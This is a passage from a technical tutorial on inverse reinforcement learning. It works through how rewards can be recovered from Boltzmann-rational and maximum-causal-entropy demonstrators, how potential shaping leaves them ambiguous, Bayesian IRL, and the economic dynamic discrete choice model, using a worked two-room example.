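where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. The table compares this with the softmax for β = 1, using σ = 1.70 so that the two models agree in room A.

| Frequency of the better action | Gap under the softmax | Gap under the probit model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 0.881 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
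| 0.990 | 4.60 | 3.95 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 5.24 |

The softmax and probit models predict similar frequencies for common mistakes, but their predictions differ proportionally more for rare ones, because the normal distribution has thinner tails than the logistic. It would take a lot of data to decide between the models. As Yellott recounts, Luce found their predictions for pairs virtually identical. With a true gap of 4.6, for example, the softmax predicts a mistake in 1% of choices and the probit model in 0.34%. An observer who sees mistakes in 1% of choices would infer a gap of 4.60 under the softmax but 3.95 under the probit model.

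Choice frequencies from a single state cannot show whether the softmax noise model is correct, because a softmax over some set of values can exactly reproduce any frequencies, as long as none is zero. Economists have the same difficulty with consumer choices, where they cannot test assumptions about the noise independently of assumptions about the preferences. *Time Will Tell* (2018) proposes recording how long people take to decide. If the response times satisfy a certain condition, the choices reveal which option people prefer without any assumption about the distribution of the noise. Most IRL methods use only states and actions, so they have to assume a noise model without testing it.

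### Experiments with irrational demonstrators

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much a learner gains or loses when demonstrators are imperfect. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward. They generated 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three states gave a reward when the demonstrator left them, and each reward had four possible values, giving 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The demonstrator pursued one of the 64 for 3, 15 or 30 steps. A learner that knew exactly how the demonstrator made decisions then updated its beliefs about the reward with Bayes' rule. The score was the log loss, which is lower when the learner gives the true reward a higher probability.

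They compared a rational demonstrator with eight kinds of irrational one. Some looked only a few steps ahead or discounted the future too steeply, while others misjudged the odds. One was the own-value softmax demonstrator, which they call Boltzmann-rational. For every kind except the one with a distorted perception of gains and losses, at least one setting was more informative to the learner than the rational demonstrator. After 30 steps, an optimist was the most informative, followed by one that underestimated its control over events and then by the softmax with β = 10.

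These are the best settings of each kind, which Chan and her colleagues selected before running their statistical comparison. Many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones. The experiment shows that some irrational demonstrators are more informative than rational ones, but it doesn't show that a typical irrational demonstrator is.

Chan and colleagues also prove that the difference can be as large as possible, using a choice much like the one in room A. The first action has a reward of θ, a whole number from 1 to n, and the second has a reward of 0. A rational demonstrator always takes the first action, so the learner learns nothing about θ. A softmax demonstrator takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so the learner can work out θ from this probability. The proof assumes that the learner knows the probability exactly. In practice,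 estimating it closely enough to identify θ would require a very long record if βθ is large.

Their driving simulation shows that irrationality can help a learner infer the reward even without any randomness. Four candidate rewards differed in how much the driver cared about keeping to a target speed. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in the next lane under all four, so observing it reduced the learner's initial uncertainty of log 4 = 1.386 by only 0.004. A driver that planned three steps ahead merged under some of the rewards, but left the road to overtake when it cared enough about speed. It drove worse, but its behaviour depended more on its reward, so observing it reduced the uncertainty by 0.696, about half.

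All these gains require the learner to know how the demonstrator is irrational. When the learner assumed a softmax with β = 10 for every irrational demonstrator, the increase in log loss was much larger than the differences between kinds of demonstrator had been. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior beliefs. For example, in a gridworld, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a small reward nearby because it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A learner who assumes a softmax concludes that the nearby reward is almost as large as the distant one.

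The learner's model of the demonstrator did not have to be perfect, though. The learner often did better when it assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong degree than when it assumed the softmax. It also did better than with the softmax when it modeled a short planning horizon as steep discounting, or the reverse.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found a similar problem with demonstrators that were still learning the task. In a gridworld with 25 candidate rewards, the true reward had a prior probability of 4%. If the observer was wrong about whether the demonstrator was still learning, this probability was only marginally higher after 181 demonstrations.

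With the right assumption, a demonstrator that is still learning can reveal things that a settled softmax demonstrator cannot. Giles and Chan built a small task with four rewards that differ only by shaping, so a softmax over settled Q-values gives the same behaviour under all of them. A novice that starts with every estimate at zero behaves differently under each, because shaping changes its estimates for the actions it has tried and leaves the untried ones at zero. In the simulation with β = 5, the observer became certain of the true reward.

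### Demonstrators of known lower skill

An observer who does not trust any formula for how demonstrators make mistakes can instead use knowledge of how much worse one demonstrator is than another. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) adds weaker demonstrators to an optimal one. For each weaker demonstrator, the observer knows an upper bound ξ on how far its expected return falls below the optimal one from any state.

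This limits the penalties g from the previous section's formula. Whenever a weaker demonstrator takes an inferior action, it loses that action's value gap, and its total expected loss cannot exceed ξ:

Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π₂(a|s) g(s,a) ≤ ξ

Here π₂ is the weaker demonstrator's policy and d(s) is the expected number of times it visits state s, with later visits discounted. There is one such inequality for each possible starting state.

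Suppose a second demonstrator takes the inferior action in room A with probability 0.119, and the observer knows the demonstrator's average loss there is at most 0.5. Then 0.119·g ≤ 0.5, so the value gap g is at most 4.2. This bound holds whether the demonstrator errs at a fixed rate, follows a softmax or has some other weakness. If the observer knew the average loss was exactly 0.238, dividing by 0.119 would give a gap of 2, the same answer as the log-odds formula. With either method, the observer needs a number from outside the demonstrations to set the scale, either the demonstrator's β or its loss in units of reward.

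An upper limit on the loss gives only an upper limit on the gap. The zero reward is therefore never ruled out, because no demonstrator loses anything under it. Shaping isn't ruled out either, since the limits constrain g but not V. The toll reward, which charges 101 for entering a room worth 100, is ruled out by a weaker demonstrator that always goes right and loses at most 0.5, because going right would lose 1 under that reward. A toll of 100.5 would still be consistent with this demonstrator. A weaker demonstrator that behaves exactly like the optimal one doesn't rule out anything.

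Poiani and colleagues also show that learning the smaller set of rewards takes at least as much data as learning from the optimal demonstrator alone, and that it can take much more if the weaker demonstrators spread their choices over so many actions that each action is rare.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, the observer knows an upper limit on each demonstrator's loss and keeps only the rewards under which no demonstrator exceeds its limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The truly optimal behaviour is close to optimal under all the remaining rewards if every reward that makes it clearly inferior would put some demonstrator over its limit.

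That condition can fail even when the demonstrators together cover everything. For example, suppose two rooms are equally likely, and the right action in each is worth 1 more than the wrong one. One demonstrator chooses the right action only in the first room and the other only in the second, so each loses 0.5 on average. If the observer sets both limits at 0.5, a reward that swaps right and wrong in both rooms fits as well as the true one.

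The paper's main experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 teleporting portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. The paper measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short under the inferred reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty, although none of them was close to optimal. A maximum-entropy method given the same demonstrations barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method assumed softmax-like noise with β = 1 for everyone, while these demonstrators erred because they didn't know about the other portals. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the harm from a wrong noise model than of how well a softmax works when it is the right one.

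## Recovering rewards from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator

If a demonstrator applies a softmax to Q*, an observer who knows its policy and β can calculate the exact difference in Q* between any two actions in the same state. An observer of an optimal demonstrator can freely choose a value V(s) for each state and a penalty g(s,a) for each rejected action. With a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, only the values remain free, because the frequencies of its mistakes determine the penalties.

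### From frequencies to rewards

The observer works through each state separately:

1. Take the logarithm of each action's probability.
2. Subtract the largest of these logarithms.
3. Divide by β.

The results are the optimal advantages A*(s,a). To see why, write the policy in terms of advantages and take logarithms:

log π(a|s) = βA*(s,a) − log Σ_b exp(βA*(s,b))

The last term is the same for every action in the state. The best action has an advantage of zero, so its log-probability consists of that term alone, and subtracting it from the others leaves βA*. The observer then picks any value V(s) for each state, with 0 at the end of the task, and calculates

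r(s,a) = A*(s,a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

In the two-room task, β = 1, so the third step changes nothing. The last two columns of the table use different choices of V.

| State | Action | Probability | Logarithm | Advantage | Reward if V = 0 everywhere | Reward if V = 2 at the start, 2 in A, 1.9 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left | 0.525 | −0.644 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start | right | 0.475 | −0.744 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
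| Room A | first | 0.881 | −0.127 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Room A | second | 0.119 | −2.127 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Room B | first | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Room B | second | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |

The last column is the true reward, but the observer cannot know that. Setting V to 0.1 at the start and 0 in both rooms gives another reward that fits the demonstrator's behavior, with 0.1 for going left, 0 for going right, and −2 for the second action in room A. Under that reward, the two rooms are equally good and the demonstrator has a slight preference for the left corridor itself.

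### Why the formula finds every fitting reward and no others

The formula is the one for an optimal demonstrator, with −A* as the penalty g, so the earlier proof applies. Because the largest advantage in each state is zero, V satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, and the new reward has optimal Q-values V(s) + A*(s,a). V(s) is the same for all actions in a state, so it cancels in the softmax, and the new reward produces the observed policy.

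For any reward r that fits, the advantages in each state can differ from the calculated ones only by a constant, because two lists of numbers give the same softmax probabilities only if they differ by a constant. The largest advantage in each state is zero in both lists, so the constant is zero. The Bellman equation then gives r(s,a) = V*(s) + A*(s,a) − γE[V*(s′)], which is the formula with V = V*.

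Two fitting rewards r₁ and r₂ share the same advantages. If V₁ and V₂ are their optimal values and Φ = V₁ − V₂, subtracting one formula from the other gives

r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a) = γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. If rewards are defined on transitions, S′-redistribution can also change them while leaving every r(s,a) unchanged. A Boltzmann-rational policy therefore determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3.3, which also covers the MCE demonstrator, and Skalse and Abate restate it as Theorem 45.

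The 2023 proof covers a wider family of demonstrators, which apply a softmax to the advantages of some fixed policy π₀. Those advantages average to zero when weighted by π₀'s action probabilities, so an observer who knows π₀ can subtract the same weighted average of the demonstrator's log-probabilities instead of the largest log-probability. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, π₀ is an optimal policy, which the observer can find by taking the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state. The 2024 proof has a misprint in its construction of the shaping term, where the discount γ multiplies the potential of the current state instead of that of the next state. The argument works once this is corrected.

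### What the frequencies rule out

For the two-room task, a reward fits exactly when

r(A1) = r(A2) + 2

r(B1) = r(B2)

r(left) + r(A1) = r(right) + r(B1) + 0.1

For an optimal demonstrator, the first and last of these conditions were only inequalities. Three equations in six unknown rewards leave three numbers free, one for each state in which the demonstrator chooses. The four reward functions compared earlier all fit an optimal demonstrator who goes left and takes the first action in room A, but they predict very different action frequencies for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1.

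| Reward | Goes left | First action in room A | First action in room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.525 | 0.881 | 0.5 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Toll | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.5 |
| Taste for left | 0.993 | 0.502 | 0.5 |

The constant reward makes every action equally good, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would choose uniformly in every state. Any unequal frequency rules it out. It also rules out every shaped version of the constant, including the earlier degenerate reward with values of −50 and 70. (The exception, as before, is a task where the agent controls the number of steps.)

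Shaped rewards still fit the demonstrator's behavior, however extreme they look. The toll reward doesn't fit, but only because the gaps between its action values are wrong. It fits perfectly if the observer changes the penalty for going right from 101 to 100.1 and the penalty for the second action in room A from 1 to 2.

### What the observer must already know

The observer needs β to convert log-probabilities into units of reward. A later section covers the case where β is unknown. The observer needs the transition probabilities and the discount only after this conversion, to turn advantages into rewards. The effect of an error in them depends on V.

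Setting V = 0 avoids the problem in one sense. The reward is then A*, its optimal values are zero everywhere, and a Boltzmann-rational agent behaves the same way under it whatever the transitions or discount. For the same reason, this reward cannot predict how the demonstrator would behave in a different environment. If the corridors are swapped so that room A is on the right, an agent with the true reward goes right with probability 0.525, while an agent with the reward A* still goes left with that probability.

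Other choices of V are sensitive to errors. The demonstrator in the two-room task does not discount, but suppose the observer assumes γ = 0.9. With V equal to 0 at the start and in room A and 100 in room B, the inferred reward for going right is −0.1 − 90 = −90.1. An agent that does not discount then collects a total of 9.9 by going right and at most 0 by going left, so it prefers the wrong room. With the true values of 2, 2 and 1.9, the same mistake gives rewards of 0.2 for going left and 0.19 for going right, and the agent still prefers left.

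The general reason is that a shaping term for one discount is not a shaping term for another:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

An agent with discount γ₂ can ignore the part in brackets. The rest is a real reward for entering s′, and it can be arbitrarily large because nothing limits Φ. Skalse and Abate prove that if the agent's actions have some influence on where it goes, even a tiny difference between the two discounts means that some rewards that fit the behaviour have the wrong optimal policies. On their 0-to-1 scale, the difference between two rewards that fit the same behaviour can be arbitrarily close to 1. They use S′-redistribution to prove a similar result for a change in the transition probabilities. These are worst cases, and an observer with good reason to keep V small faces a much smaller error.

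Using a discount factor of any size also means assuming that the demonstrator discounts exponentially, and there is a lot of evidence that people do not. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider hyperbolic discounting, where a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt). In their example, a person can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefits (+30). They can go home for 0 instead of buying the membership or instead of exercising. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 beforehand. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home.

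Suppose this person does not foresee the change of mind and applies a softmax with β = 1 to these totals. They buy the membership with probability 0.731 and then exercise with probability 0.269. An observer who assumes exponential discounting, and knows that going home is worth 0, calculates that a person with a membership can do no better than go home, so having a membership is worth 0. The observer can then explain the purchase only by concluding that buying a membership is itself worth 1, when in fact it costs 1. The inversion fails because it uses a single V(s) for both the value of a state to someone in it and its value to someone one step away, which differ under hyperbolic discounting. Skalse and Abate show that, in general, observing an agent that discounts non-exponentially does not give enough information to identify the correct optimal policy.

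Finally, the demonstrator must take every available action with some probability. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no finite reward gives an action zero probability. An available action can still be missing from a short record by chance. In twenty visits to room A, the demonstrator has about an 8% probability of taking only the first action. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat a missing action as merely rare. The observer must also know which actions were available, since an unavailable action and a very bad one could both be missing from the record.

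The proof does not assume that the policy came from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Any policy for a whole task that gives every action a positive probability therefore has rewards that fit it, just as the frequencies in a single state did. The observer cannot use such a policy to refute the model. In the gym example, the inferred taste for buying memberships reproduces the person's choices exactly.

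### Recorded trajectories

So far the observer has known the demonstrator's full policy. Recorded trajectories provide almost as much information, because a noisy demonstrator eventually visits every state it can reach, and the observer can count the actions it takes in each one. Theorem 3.4 of Skalse and colleagues states that the distribution of trajectories determines the reward up to potential shaping, S′-redistribution and arbitrary changes to unreachable transitions, which are steps that cannot occur on any path from a starting state.

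Every state in the two-room task is reachable. The demonstrator enters room B in 47.5% of episodes, so recordings show that its two actions are equally good.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, but a demonstrator may visit some reachable states very rarely. If it has to make ten mistakes in a row to reach some room, each with probability 0.119, it gets there about six times in ten billion episodes, so the observer learns practically nothing about its choices there.

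### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

With a limited record the observer has only estimates of the frequencies. In 80 episodes, the standard error of the log-odds at the start is about 0.22, more than twice the true gap of 0.1, and it takes about 10,000 episodes to bring it down to 0.02. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced, handles this by giving each candidate reward a probability instead of computing a single answer. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes out the likelihood, the probability of the observed choices D under a candidate reward R:

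P(D|R) = Π_(s,a) exp(βQ*_R(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*_R(s,b))

The product is over all recorded state-action pairs, and Q*_R is the optimal Q-function for R. Multiplying this product by the prior P(R) and normalizing gives the posterior P(R|D).

The full probability of a trajectory also includes the probability of each next state. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that these factors are the same for every reward when the transition probabilities are known, so they cancel. The order of the pairs doesn't matter either. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the ability to use partial demonstrations or unconnected choices as an advantage. For example, a camera in room A alone would still provide useful data.

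Suppose that in 80 episodes the demonstrator goes left 42 times and right 38 times, and that in room A it takes the first action 37 times and the second 5 times. These are the expected counts under the true reward, rounded. This record is about 38,000 times as likely under the true reward as under the toll reward, and about a million times as likely as under the constant reward. It is more than 10⁶⁴ times as likely as under the taste for left, because a demonstrator with that reward would almost never go right.

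The record is exactly as likely under the reward A*, for which V = 0, as under the true reward. If the observer starts with equal belief in all five candidates, A* and the true reward each end up with a probability of almost one half. No record, however long, changes the relative probabilities of two rewards that differ only by shaping, so any preference between them must come from the prior.

Suppose each of the six rewards has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. As the data grow without limit, the posterior concentrates on the sets of rewards that satisfy the three equations, and its mean approaches the solution whose six values have the smallest sum of squares.

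| | Left | Right | A, first | A, second | B, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Posterior mean, unlimited data | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.85 | −1.15 | 0.15 |

The recovered value gaps of 2 in room A, 0 in room B and 0.1 at the start are correct, but the individual rewards are not. The mean even assigns a small positive reward to going right, which is the worse choice. The posterior reflects this uncertainty, because the standard deviation of the reward in room B never falls below 3.2, but an observer who reports only the mean omits it. A uniform prior over all real numbers would be no more neutral, because it would spread the posterior evenly over an infinite range of shaped rewards, which is not a probability distribution.

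Estimates are much better when the prior contains real knowledge. In the earlier example, where only the reward in room B was unknown, optimal behaviour led to an average estimate of −4 or 1, depending on the prior. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals the gap of 0.1 at the start, so with enough data the estimate converges to 1.9 under either prior.

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls exact inference of the posterior intractable even in the simplest setting. Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes step by step. The algorithm starts at a random reward and proposes a nearby one. It moves there if the new reward is more probable, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new reward's probability to the old one's. Over a long enough run,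 the time spent at each reward is proportional to its posterior probability. The slow part is solving the whole MDP to find Q* for every proposed reward. The likelihood doesn't change along a shaping direction, so only the prior keeps the algorithm from drifting away in that direction.

Many users then reduce the sample to one reward, either the mean or the most probable. Ramachandran and Amir showed that optimising the mean reward minimises the expected loss of the resulting policy. The prior may favour some rewards over others that differ only by shaping, but this does not harm the policy if the environment stays the same, because shaping changes the expected total reward of every policy by the same amount.

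Ambiguity from potential shaping can do harm when the observer uses the posterior to avoid risk. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions planning for conditional value-at-risk, the average return over the worst part of a distribution, as one reason to want a distribution over rewards. But shaping can lower the return of every policy under one sampled reward and raise it under another, changing which samples count as the worst. The planner may then guard against rewards that look bad only because of an arbitrary potential. It can avoid this by measuring how far each policy's return falls short of the best policy's return under the same reward, because the potential cancels.

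Data from another environment reduce the ambiguity itself. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the likelihoods from different environments simply multiply, as long as the algorithm computes Q* for each demonstration with the transitions that applied to it. If the corridors are swapped and the demonstrator now goes right with probability 0.525, the observer gains a fourth equation:

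r(right) + r(A1) = r(left) + r(B1) + 0.1

Together with the earlier ones, it implies that r(left) = r(right) and that r(B1) is 0.1 less than r(A1). The repaired toll reward, which subtracted 100.1 for going right, no longer fits. The observer can still add one constant to both moves and another to all four room actions, since every path contains one move and one room action.

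## Recovering rewards from a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator

In the two-room task, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator goes left in 52.5% of episodes. An MCE demonstrator with the same rewards and β goes left in only 38.6%, although left is the better move. An observer who knows that an entropy bonus causes this difference can still recover the rewards, up to one free value per state. The calculation is shorter than for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator because the observer doesn't need to subtract the largest logarithm in each state.

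### The soft Bellman equation

An MCE demonstrator applies a softmax to its soft Q-values, and the soft value of a state, V(s), is (1/β) log Σ_a exp(βQ_soft(s,a)), which counts both rewards and entropy bonuses. Substituting Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] gives the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β(r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]))

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows why this equation has only one solution when γ is below 1. If two candidate value functions differ by at most d in any state, the right-hand sides differ by at most γd, because the log of a sum of exponentials never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. If both candidates are solutions, their largest difference is at most γ times itself, so it must be zero. In a task with a fixed number of steps, V is 0 at the end, and the earlier values can be computed by working backwards.

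### Why the demonstrator prefers room B

With β = 1, the soft values of the rooms are log(e² + e⁰) = 2.127 for A and log(e^1.9 + e^1.9) = 2.593 for B. These are also the soft Q-values of going left and right, since the moves have no reward. The demonstrator therefore goes left with probability

e^2.127 / (e^2.127 + e^2.593) = 0.386

and the soft value of the start is log(e^2.127 + e^2.593) = 3.080.

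| | Expected reward | Entropy | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 1.762 | 0.365 | 2.127 |
| Room B | 1.900 | 0.693 | 2.593 |

Both actions in room B are equally good, so choosing uniformly at random gives the full entropy bonus of log 2 = 0.693 without reducing the expected reward. Doing the same in room A would give the same bonus but reduce the expected reward to 1, for a total of 1.693. Always taking the first action there would give 2 and no bonus. The highest total in room A is 2.127, reached by taking the first action with probability 0.881. Room B's total is 0.466 higher, with 0.138 of the difference coming from expected reward and 0.328 from entropy.

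In a deterministic environment with γ = 1, an MCE demonstrator takes each path with probability proportional to exp(β × total reward). Here the optimal path, left and then the first action, is the most common, with probability 0.340. Each of the two paths through room B has probability 0.307, and left followed by the second action has probability 0.046. The demonstrator goes right more often than left only because two good paths start that way.

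A third action in room B, also worth 1.9, would raise the room's soft value to 2.999 and lower the probability of going left to 0.295. It would not affect a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's choice at the start, because the room's best action would still be worth 1.9. To interpret an MCE demonstrator's choices in one state, the observer must therefore know how many actions the demonstrator distinguishes in later states.

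### From frequencies to rewards

The denominator of the softmax is exp(βV(s)), so the policy is π(a|s) = exp(β(Q_soft(s,a) − V(s))). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Cao and colleagues prove that this formula works for any V. Given a policy that takes every action with positive probability, each choice of V gives exactly one reward for which that policy is the MCE policy and V is the soft value function. To check this, put the reward into the soft Bellman equation. The term γE[V(s′)] cancels, leaving

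(1/β) log Σ_a exp(log π(a|s) + βV(s)) = V(s) + (1/β) log Σ_a π(a|s) = V(s)

because the probabilities sum to 1. So V solves the equation, and since there is only one solution, V is the soft value function of the new reward. The softmax then gives back the observed policy.

Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n free values, one per state, so the two-room task again has three free values.

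| State | Action | Probability | Logarithm | Reward if V = 3.080 at the start, 2.127 in A, 2.593 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left | 0.386 | −0.953 | −0.953 + 3.080 − 2.127 = 0 |
| Start | right | 0.614 | −0.487 | −0.487 + 3.080 − 2.593 = 0 |
| Room A | first | 0.881 | −0.127 | −0.127 + 2.127 = 2 |
| Room A | second | 0.119 | −2.127 | −2.127 + 2.127 = 0 |
| Room B | first | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 + 2.593 = 1.9 |
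| Room B | second | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 + 2.593 = 1.9 |

The last column is the true reward. The observer recovers it only by choosing the right three values, and the demonstrator's behaviour gives no information about them.

A deadline can supply that information. Cao and colleagues consider a demonstrator whose reward function is the same at every step and whose final reward the observer knows. At the last step, the demonstrator weighs the immediate reward against that final reward; one step earlier, it weighs the same immediate reward against the soft values of the next states. Any change in its log-odds in a given state between the two steps reveals how those soft values differ. The observer can then determine the reward up to a constant if the demonstrator can reach every state at some common time and its actions produce sufficiently varied sequences of states. The deadline doesn't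 help in the two-room task, because each state occurs at only one step.

### The log-policy as a reward

The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere, which reduces the formula to r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s). The scaled log-policy, shown in the table's column of logarithms, is therefore itself a reward that fits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) calls such a reward myopic, because every state has a soft value of zero and an MCE demonstrator has no reason to look ahead. In room A, for example, the expected reward is −0.365 and the entropy bonus of 0.365 cancels it.

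These rewards are misleading individually, but their totals along each path are more useful. Going left gets −0.953 and going right gets −0.487, although the true reward for both moves is zero. Left followed by the first action totals −1.080, and right followed by either action totals −1.180. The left path is better by 0.1, as it should be, even though the demonstrator usually goes right.

The log-policy differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, which changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so it can replace the reward when comparing policies' expected returns. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use this to estimate how much better one policy is than another, with confidence intervals, without identifying the true reward. The comparison is valid only for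 the environment and discount in which the demonstrator acted.

Some IRL algorithms also end up with the log-policy. Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from an imitator's, and improves the imitator until the classifier can no longer tell them apart. Kang shows that, in deterministic environments, the score inside the classifier then equals log π(a|s). The algorithm is designed to split this score into a reward that depends only on the state and a shaping term. Kang finds that this recovers the true reward, up to a constant, only if four conditions hold: the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training has fully converged. The two-room task violates the first condition because the reward in room A depends on the action.

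IQ-Learn, another popular algorithm, learns Q-values and calculates a reward from them. Many rewards fit, and the algorithm's regulariser, a penalty that favours some solutions over others, determines which one it returns. *IRL Identification Boundaries*, part of the documentation for the econirl software package, warns against treating that reward as the demonstrator's uniquely identified reward.

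### The same model in economics

Economists have studied this model since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. An early application was John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines. In this model the demonstrator makes no mistakes. At each step, every action has an extra random payoff that the demonstrator sees before choosing and the observer never sees. For example, someone might go right today because the left corridor smells of paint. These payoffs are independent across actions and steps and follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero.

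The softmax and the soft value both follow from the alarm argument used earlier for errors of perception, in which the chosen action is the alarm that goes off first. The first of several alarms with rates exp(βQ₁), exp(βQ₂) and so on goes off as early, on average, as a single alarm whose rate is their sum. Having all these actions to choose from is therefore as good as having one action worth (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ). In room B, the demonstrator can take whichever of the two actions has the larger extra payoff that day, and that larger payoff averages 0.693.

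Kang proves that the two models have the same soft Bellman equation, the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, so an observer can't tell them apart from any record of states and actions. But the difference matters to anyone trying to help the demonstrator. Suppose an assistant takes over and always goes left and takes the first action, for a total of 2. If the demonstrator's randomness was just error, it used to get 1.85 on average, so the assistant adds 0.15. If the randomness came from real payoffs that the observer couldn't see, the demonstrator used to get 3.08, so the assistant makes it 1.08 worse off.

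*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, argues that despite this mathematical equivalence, reading a model's result as a preference requires assumptions about the person's options and circumstances. When a model infers that someone prefers to stay at home, the real reason may be childcare, a lack of usable transport or an activity missing from the data, and the softmax reproduces the choices in each case.

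Economists and IRL researchers also developed similar ways of fitting the model. Rust's method solves the soft Bellman equation again for every candidate reward, which is slow. In 1993, Hotz and Miller avoided the repeated solving by computing differences between Q-values directly from choice probabilities with the log-odds formula.

### Fixing one payoff in each state

Economists usually deal with the free values by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, often setting it to zero. Kang credits the proof that this is enough to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). It follows from the inversion formula. If action a₀ has a known reward of 0 in state s, then

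V(s) = −(1/β) log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s′)]

where the expectation is over the states that follow a₀. This is an ordinary Bellman equation for a demonstrator who always takes a₀ and receives −(1/β) log π(a₀|s) at each step. It has one solution, so fixing one payoff in each state amounts to choosing V.

Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the convention by fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state, for example by making them average zero. The table applies several conventions to the same MCE demonstrator. Its last row shows what each reward predicts if the corridors are swapped so that left leads to room B.

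| | True reward | V = 0 | Second action zero | Average zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going left | 0 | −0.953 | −1.9 | −0.45 |
| Going right | 0 | −0.487 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Room A, first action | 2 | −0.127 | 2 | 1 |
| Room A, second action | 0 | −2.127 | 0 | −1 |
| Room B, either action | 1.9 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of going left after the swap | 0.614 | 0.386 | 0.034 | 0.209 |

In the "second action zero" column, the observer sets the rewards for going right and for the second action in each room to zero. This is correct at the start and in room A but wrong in room B, where the true reward is 1.9. The missing 1.9 appears instead as a penalty for going left. All four reward functions produce the observed behaviour in the original building, but after the swap this function predicts that the demonstrator will go left 3.4% of the time, while the correct figure is 61.4%.

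Kang calls the convention a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. That is true as long as the environment stays the same. To predict behaviour in a changed environment, an observer needs the fixed payoffs to be correct, or at least wrong in a way that doesn't affect the prediction. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest using subject-matter knowledge to choose these payoffs. For example, it may be reasonable to give zero immediate reward to an outside option, such as buying nothing.

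### Reference policies and language models

The soft value of room B depends on how many actions it has because the entropy bonus treats all actions alike. A reference policy π_ref can give them different weights. The demonstrator then maximises its expected reward minus, at each step, 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its policy and π_ref. This divergence is Σ_a π(a|s) log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)], which is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The derivation for the entropy bonus goes through with π_ref(a|s) as a weight in the sum:

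V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(βQ(s,a))

r(s,a) = (1/β) log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

If π_ref is uniform, room B is worth 1.9 whether it has two equally good actions or three. More generally, the demonstrator behaves like an MCE demonstrator that receives an additional reward of (1/β) log π_ref(a|s).

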